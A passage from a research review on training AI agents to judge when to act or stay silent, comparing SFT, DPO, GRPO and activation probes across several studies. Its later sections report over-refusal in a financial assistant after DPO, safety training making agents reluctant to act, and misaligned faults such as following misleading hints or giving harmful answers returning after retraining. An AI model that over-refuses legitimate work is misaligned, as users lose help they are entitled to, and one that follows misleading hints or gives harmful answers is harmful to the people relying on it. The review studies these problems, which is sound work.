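*EmpDPO* compared the two sources of SFT examples using the same starting model, preference pairs and settings. One version replayed real recordings from the original SFT data, and the other trained on the chosen samples from the preference pairs, which the model had generated. Both versions avoided the collapse into unintelligible speech and were equally good at emphasis. But training on the chosen samples made the speech 5.7 decibels louder and lowered an automatic quality score from 4.4 to 3.7. Replaying real recordings kept the loudness at its earlier level.

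Another 10,000 steps of SFT without DPO barely changed any of the scores, so the extra training alone didn't cause the gain. The result favours replay over an anchor when the chosen samples have faults, since an anchor trains the model to copy those faults along with the behaviour the developer wants. This evidence comes from speech synthesis, where the original recordings were good examples, but an assistant's original SFT data may contain the interruptions that DPO is supposed to remove.

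The SFT term seems to work best with a small weight. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights (λ) between 0.01 and 0.5 on a chat model and got the best results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a comparison of chat answers, at 0.03. It stopped at 0.5 because at that weight the SFT loss was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training.

But two losses of equal size can influence the model unequally. Imitation can dominate the first updates, as in Agentic-DPO. At β = 0.1, an anchor with λ = 0.5 initially pushes the chosen response up ten times as strongly as DPO does. The best weight also varies by task, and *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* reports that the effect of its SFT loss does too. A developer should therefore test several weights.

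### The missing test of replay for null actions

A limited search found no published experiment that tests replay directly on the decision to act or wait. Such an experiment would train an agent on teacher labels, then train it further with DPO, once with supervised replay and once without. *EmpDPO* uses nearly this design, but for speech synthesis. *DeLoop* and *PREFINE* test anchors on the chosen actions, and *DeLoop*'s order experiment tests SFT after DPO.

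The two-action calculation suggests a design for the missing test. Three versions of the agent would start from the same SFT model and train on the same preference pairs. The first would have no replay, the second would replay only labelled actions, and the third would also replay null actions from similar moments. If the calculation holds for real models, replaying only labelled actions should raise the false-action rate most at moments that resemble the replayed ones. Adding null actions should prevent much of that increase while still protecting the remarks and tool calls that users need.

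## Whether training improves judgement or only makes the agent quieter

Training can lower an agent's false-action rate by improving its discrimination (how well it tells which moments call for action) or by raising its threshold (how much evidence it needs before it acts). If training mostly raises the threshold, a developer can get the same restraint by training a model with imitation learning and raising its threshold afterwards. Preference pairs and new rewards would then add work without improving judgement. Their supporters need to show that an agent trained with them misses fewer needed actions than an equally quiet agent trained by imitation.

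### Comparing agents that are equally quiet

A fair test compares how many needed actions two agents miss when their false-action rates are the same. The tester measures how often the first agent acts when it shouldn't on one set of moments, then adjusts the second agent's threshold until its rate on that set matches. The tester then counts the needed actions each agent misses on a fresh set. For a one-word decision, the threshold applies to the probability that the model gives to acting. If the agent reasons in writing first, that probability depends on what it happened to write, so the tester has to sample several times and apply the threshold to the share of samples in which the agent acts.

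When only a system's actions are visible, a simpler check is to compare the trained agent with the original agent after blocking some of the original's actions at random. Suppose the original acts 30% of the time when it should stay silent and 90% of the time when it should act. Blocking half of its actions at random lowers these rates to 15% and 45%. If training also lowers the false-action rate to 15%, it has done better than random blocking only if the trained agent acts more than 45% of the time when it should. This is a low bar, because raising a sensible threshold also beats random blocking by removing the doubtful actions first.

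With one pair of error rates for each agent, we can also estimate discrimination by making an assumption. Suppose the strength of the agent's evidence for acting follows a bell curve at moments that call for action, and another of the same width at moments that call for silence. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-action rate),

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area below it. Changing the threshold changes both terms equally, so d′ stays the same. The estimate can be quite accurate. For the untrained model that Mendi and Bent let reason first, it implies an AUROC of 0.65, and they measured 0.637.

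It is less favourable to preference pairs than the raw error rates are when applied to the larger model in *When2Call*. The last column shows each model's expected recall if its threshold were set to give a false-action rate of 15.5%.

| Training | False-action rate | Recall | d′ | Expected recall at 15.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline SFT | 54.1% | 97.4% | 1.84 | 80% |
| SFT with *When2Call* | 24.0% | 88.3% | 1.90 | 81% |
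| Baseline, then pairs | 15.5% | 76.6% | 1.74 | 77% |

By this estimate, raising the baseline's threshold would have prevented as many wrong calls as preference training did, while losing slightly fewer correct ones. Both kinds of training seem mainly to have made the model quieter. The differences in d′ are too small to rank the methods, because the estimate assumes bell curves and the model was choosing among four responses.

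### EgoVoice: better timing from an agent that speaks more

*EgoVoice* provides evidence that preference training can improve judgement. The assistant trained in the study watches through a head-mounted camera while somebody does a practical task, such as assembling furniture, and gives spoken advice. The examples come from HoloAssist, a set of recordings in which a human instructor guides the person doing the task. After cleaning the audio and replacing the voices with synthetic ones, the study had 1,249 sessions for training and 170 for testing.

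The model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, receives one video frame and one second of sound at a time, along with written instructions for the task. Each second it chooses either to listen, which is the null action, or to speak. SFT taught it to copy the instructor's choices and words. The study then built preference pairs from the SFT model's own behaviour:

1. The model produced ten versions of its behaviour over the same 60 seconds.
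2. The study gave each version an F1 score for timing. A remark counted as well timed if it began between 2.5 seconds before and 1.5 seconds after one of the instructor's remarks.
3. The version with the highest score became the chosen response, and one of the three lowest became the rejected response.
4. The study dropped the pair if their scores differed by less than 0.10.

This left 5,335 pairs. The main version of DPO divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length, so longer responses don't automatically count for more. The table compares it with SFT and three other versions of preference training. SimPO is a related loss with no reference model. The scores are averages over sessions, and the last column measures how closely the words of well-timed remarks matched the instructor's.

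| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Content similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.467 | 0.235 | 0.274 | 0.684 |
| DPO, main version (β = 0.1) | 0.482 | 0.285 | 0.324 | 0.649 |
| DPO without length correction (β = 0.1) | 0.458 | 0.261 | 0.298 | 0.651 |
| SimPO | 0.457 | 0.309 | 0.328 | 0.641 |
| DPO, main version (β = 0.5) | 0.401 | 0.371 | 0.345 | 0.617 |

The main version raised F1 by 0.050 and improved both precision and recall. An agent that only lowers its threshold for speaking usually gains recall but loses precision, so this result suggests better timing. F1 alone would not be enough to show this. With β = 0.5 (last row), F1 was higher still, but precision fell well below that of SFT, and the study describes the agent as speaking more often "without meaningful content".

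The gain in precision is small, though, and each result comes from a single training run. The other three versions in the table raised F1 but lowered precision, so the main version's rise of 0.015 could be chance. Precision rose more, from 0.488 to 0.521, in the text that the model generated before turning it into speech. The study did not adjust the SFT model to speak as often as the DPO model, which would have directly tested whether DPO improved judgement. None of its six baselines is a clock-only rule of the kind that outscored published systems on cooking videos.

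This agent spoke more after DPO. The approximate number of remarks it made for each instructor remark, calculated by dividing recall by precision, rose from 0.50 to 0.59, and the number of ill-timed remarks rose from about 0.27 to 0.31. The choice of pairs helps explain the increase. Every 60-second window contained at least one instructor remark, so a version that stayed silent throughout scored zero and could never be the chosen response. *EgoVoice* is therefore evidence that pairs can improve timing, but not that they can teach an agent to stay silent for a whole minute.

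The DPO model timed its remarks better than the SFT model, but its advice was slightly worse. Content similarity fell, and the remarks fitted the current step less precisely. The study compared each well-timed remark with the instructor's remark at that moment and with the two before and after it. The instructor's remark at that moment was the closest match for 59.5% of the SFT model's remarks and 52.8% of the DPO model's. The DPO pairs rewarded only timing, not content. Training on pairs selected to improve both produced an agent that was worse than the SFT model on both.

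People who watched clips of the two assistants preferred DPO 36.1% of the time and SFT 33.3%, and rated the rest as ties. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so either the better timing mattered little to them or the weaker advice offset it.

### When the information is already in the model

Training may not need to teach an agent when to act if the model already has the necessary information. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tests this with When2Tool, a benchmark in which every task comes with a suitable tool but many don't need it. Easy tasks include multiplying small numbers and naming the capital of France. Hard tasks include arithmetic with trillions and questions about invented places that the model can answer only by looking them up.

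The study's first attempt to reduce needless calls was a prompt telling six models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. This cut calls on easy tasks, but also on hard tasks, where the models needed them. On average, the prompt lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard ones. Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool didn't solve the problem. The two Llama models wrote that they intended to call a tool but almost never produced a valid call, and the smaller one's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

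The information was nevertheless available in the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. From these numbers, x, the study's classifier, a linear probe, estimated the probability that the model would fail without a tool:

p = σ(w · x + b).

Here w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant and σ is the same S-shaped function as in DPO. The probe learned w and b from 900 tasks, which takes seconds on an ordinary processor and does not change the language model.

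To use the probe, the researchers set a threshold on p and wrote the first sentence of each reply for the model. The reply began "I can solve this directly without using a tool." when p was below the threshold, and "I need to use a tool for this question." when it was above. The model then continued the reply and could still do the opposite. The table compares this method, at a threshold of 0.5, with two prompts. All figures are changes from the ordinary prompt, averaged over the six models, with accuracy in percentage points.

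| Method | Calls per easy task | Accuracy, easy | Calls per hard task | Accuracy, hard | Calls per task, all | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use tools sparingly" | −0.55 | −6.3 | −0.35 | −11.1 | −0.46 | −8.4 |
| "Do not use tools" | −0.72 | −18.1 | −0.69 | −41.4 | −0.71 | −28.7 |
| Probe | −0.66 | −1.1 | −0.24 | −0.8 | −0.48 | −1.7 |

The probe cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The prompt to use tools sparingly removed almost as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. This is close to a matched comparison, but it matches the total number of calls, not the false-action rate. The probe's 1.7-point loss is also an average across models with very different results. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points with the probe, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2.

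A further experiment on Qwen3-4B compared the probe with a threshold on the model's own probability of starting a tool call. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe had an accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 85.6% for the model's probability. A third method, which asked the model whether it could solve the task unaided and used its probability of answering "No", had an accuracy of 87.1%. So the activations contained information about whether a tool was needed that was not fully reflected in the model's decision. This limits what a developer can achieve by raising the threshold for a tool call, and leaves room for training to improve the decision itself.

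Ordinary SFT didn't produce that improvement, even when the study increased the training examples from 900 to 6,000. Qwen3-4B's calls rose from 0.94 to 1.00 per task, while a lighter form of fine-tuning left them at 0.94. The study did not try preference pairs, so we don't know whether they would have done better.

The probe might also depend on superficial signs of difficulty, such as very long numbers. Within a single level of difficulty, it still separated necessary from unnecessary calls with an AUROC of at least 0.83 in every model, so it did more than tell easy tasks from hard ones. But a second probe, trained only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, gave an accuracy of 82.2% at similar numbers of calls, close to the original's 84.8%. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't ruled out surface cues. In a group chat, where the need for a remark depends on what other people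 will say next, a model's activations may contain much less of the necessary information.

### When caution spreads too far

Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, describes over-suppression in a working product, an assistant for financial advisers. Its model, Qwen3-14B, was trained with SFT and then GRPO, with a large penalty for breaking the rules on financial advice. An automatic checker applied the penalty but missed subtler violations. For example, when an adviser asked about a client's recent withdrawals, the assistant gave the amount, then speculated that the client was losing confidence in the market and recommended monitoring her emotional state.

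DPO was meant to remove remarks like these. Compliance officers compared several responses to each sensitive question and produced 2,038 preference pairs. After training, the assistant reported the withdrawal and stopped there, but its over-refusal rate was 8%. Liu added about 300 pairs that preferred a helpful answer to an overcautious one and raised β from 0.1 to 0.2. The over-refusal rate then fell to 1.5%.

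Both changes should help. Opposite pairs counter the general drift towards caution and can also teach the model which questions are safe to answer. A higher β only reduces how far the model has to move to fit its preference pairs. Liu made both changes together, so the result doesn't show whether the model got better at telling safe questions from unsafe ones or only became less cautious.

The final assistant broke the rules in 0.8% of test cases, so neither error was common. Liu credits DPO with cutting violations from 12%, but that figure comes from the assistant's predecessor. Versions trained with simpler GRPO rewards and no DPO had already reached about 6%. Liu also doesn't report the violation rate before the extra pairs were added, so readers can't tell whether reducing refusals increased violations, and other researchers can't check because the test questions are private.

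Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, measured both safety and helpfulness using ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the record. All 19 open models that Plaut tried were similarly quick to act and scored poorly on safety. After safety training, Qwen asked the user to confirm the dose.

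He collected attempts at these tasks from 27 models and had a language model score each one from 0 to 3 for safety, and separately for helpfulness. Each preference pair consisted of two attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2. He trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on safety pairs alone, on helpfulness pairs alone, on one set and then the other (in both orders), or on pairs chosen by the average of the two scores. He then tested them on tasks they had not trained on, using a different model as the judge.

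In every configuration, gains in safety went with losses in helpfulness. The changes from the original models lay close to one straight line (R² = 0.77). Even training on both goals at once gave a result near that line. We would expect this if DPO changed how readily the agents acted but didn't improve their judgement.

The data included a better policy, in which the agent first uses its tools to find a safe way to do the task and can then score 3 on both measures. GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the training attempts, scored well on both. The models may have needed more such examples, since the combined training sets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, while each of the others had more than 10,000. The models may also have been too weak to copy the strategy.

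The scoring accounts for part of the trade-off. An agent that spots missing information and offers the user clear options typically gets 3 for safety but only 2 for helpfulness. In a real conversation, the user could reply and the agent could finish the job, but in ToolEmu the attempt ends before the user can reply. But the two scores were almost unrelated across the training attempts, so the scoring alone doesn't force every agent to trade helpfulness for safety.

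### Whether restraint lasts

A developer often trains a model further after teaching it restraint, for example to improve its reasoning. Plaut's two training orders test what survives. He defined the persistence of safety as

[Safety(S, H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)],

where S is training on safety pairs, H is training on helpfulness pairs, and (S, H) is the first followed by the second. If the average safety score is 1.0 after H alone, 2.0 after S alone and 1.84 after both, persistence is 0.84. A value of 0 means that helpfulness training completely undid the safety training, and 1 means that it had no effect on safety.

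The average persistence of safety was 0.84 at both β = 0.05 and β = 0.1, with individual models ranging from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second, helpfulness hardly persisted, averaging 0.11 and 0.04 respectively, so training added caution much more easily than it removed it.

The pull towards the reference model doesn't explain this. In the second stage, DPO discouraged large moves away from the safety-trained model, but the first stage discouraged moves away from the original model just as strongly and still changed its behaviour far more. Plaut could not rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. Because the safety-trained agents lay near the same line as the others, the lasting effect may have been a reluctance to act rather than better judgement about when to act.

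*DeLoop* reported the opposite result. SFT after DPO brought back many of the repeated tool calls. The SFT data probably contained examples of the unwanted action, while Plaut's second stage used preference pairs that rewarded helpful attempts. The content of later training may matter as much as the method that first taught restraint.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning. They gave models a fault, removed it with different methods, and then trained the models further to see whether it returned. They tested a narrow fault, following misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, and a broad one, giving harmful answers to many kinds of question. Some of the further training used examples of the fault, and some used unrelated reasoning problems.

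Their own method, PEARL, adds to GRPO by having the model continue from partway through a stored faulty answer, as well as answer each question from the beginning. GRPO then rewards continuations that recover. This gives the model practice at recovering from situations that ordinary GRPO would seldom reach once the fault became rare. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, followed a misleading hint on questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

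| Method | After removing the fault | After unrelated training | After training on the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

SFT and ordinary GRPO were about equally durable here, so reinforcement learning had no general advantage. Starting from faulty answers did improve durability. For the broad fault, GRPO after a short SFT stage was also more durable than SFT alone. After the most extensive retraining, the rate of harmful answers rose back to 14.8% with SFT and 6.3% with GRPO, but stayed below 2% with PEARL.

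The ranking also depended on the model. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, SFT resisted the heaviest retraining on the narrow fault better than PEARL did. GRPO without an SFT stage failed to remove that fault, leaving it in 74.8% of cases, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 25.1%. He and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the sampled answers, which can also stop GRPO from teaching an agent to stay silent.

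These experiments are only indirect evidence about restraint. The faults were wrong or harmful answers, not needless actions, and the main comparison did not include DPO. PEARL's approach could still apply to agents. For example, a developer could start training from conversations in which the assistant has already interrupted twice, and reward it for staying silent after that.

Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem. Plaut's safety gains carried over to new ToolEmu tasks, but those tasks use the same kinds of simulated tools as the training tasks. The tool-call probe provides better evidence about less familiar inputs. On When2Tool, the probe for Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.948. When the researchers applied it unchanged to six sets of factual questions with a search tool, its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, so it still distinguished needed searches from needless ones, but much less well.

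Retraining the probe on each set of questions helped on most of them. On two sets that require combining facts, it cut searches by at least half, and accuracy rose by nearly 3 points. On simpler questions from NQ, a collection of real search queries, it removed only 6% of searches and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. With 250 questions per test, 2.8 points is only seven answers. The researchers also reported the best threshold for each set after seeing the results, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would in use.

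### An experiment that would settle the disagreement

None of these studies varies only the training loss. *EgoVoice* compares SFT with SFT followed by DPO, so the second model has also had more training. *When2Call* changes the mix of examples along with the loss. Plaut uses only DPO, and He and colleagues do not use it. A better experiment would start every version from the same model and use the same moments, labels and share of null actions.

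Tool calls would be a good setting, because the experimenter can run each task with and without the tool and see whether the call was needed. As in Agentic-DPO, the starting model's most probable wrong action would become the rejected response. The share of null actions would match the share expected in use. The versions would then differ as follows:

- SFT would train on the right action.
- DPO would train on the same right action, paired with the wrong one.
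- A third version would add an SFT term to the DPO loss, using the same right actions.
- GRPO would start from the same moments and reward the model according to the same labels.

Each method should get the same amount of compute. SFT needs less compute per example, so it would get more passes over the data or a wider search for good settings. Each version would also need several training runs, because differences of a point or two can come from chance.

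The experimenter would then set each model's threshold on separate data and compare the models' AUROC and their recall at false-action rates such as 5%, 10% and 20%. The test would need to be much larger than most existing ones. By a standard calculation, reliably distinguishing 80% recall from 85% takes, for each model, about 900 moments that call for action. If 13% of moments call for action, the test would need roughly 7,000 moments per model. Testing every model on the same moments would reduce this number somewhat.

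If the SFT, DPO and GRPO versions all had the same recall at each false-action rate, the choice of loss would affect only how readily the agent acts, and developers could use SFT and set the threshold themselves. Higher recall for DPO at the same false-action rate would show that the model learns something from rejected actions that it doesn't learn from the right actions alone. Higher recall for GRPO would be evidence for training on the model's own attempts. Comparing GRPO with a second version rewarded only for correct final answers would show how much the penalty for needless calls contributes.

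The experiment should include single-word decisions as well as complete tool calls. When the model chooses between two words, SFT and DPO push it in the same direction, so any advantage from training on preference pairs should appear mainly in the complete calls.

A probe trained on the starting model's activations, with the same labels, would show how much of the judgement the model had before any of this training. If the probe matched the best trained model, training would only have taught the model to use information it already had in deciding whether to act. The experimenter could then give every version the same further training on ordinary tasks and measure recall and the false-action rate again, on familiar tasks and with tools that none of the models had seen. The results would show whether an agent that still made few needless calls had kept its judgement or had only stayed quiet.
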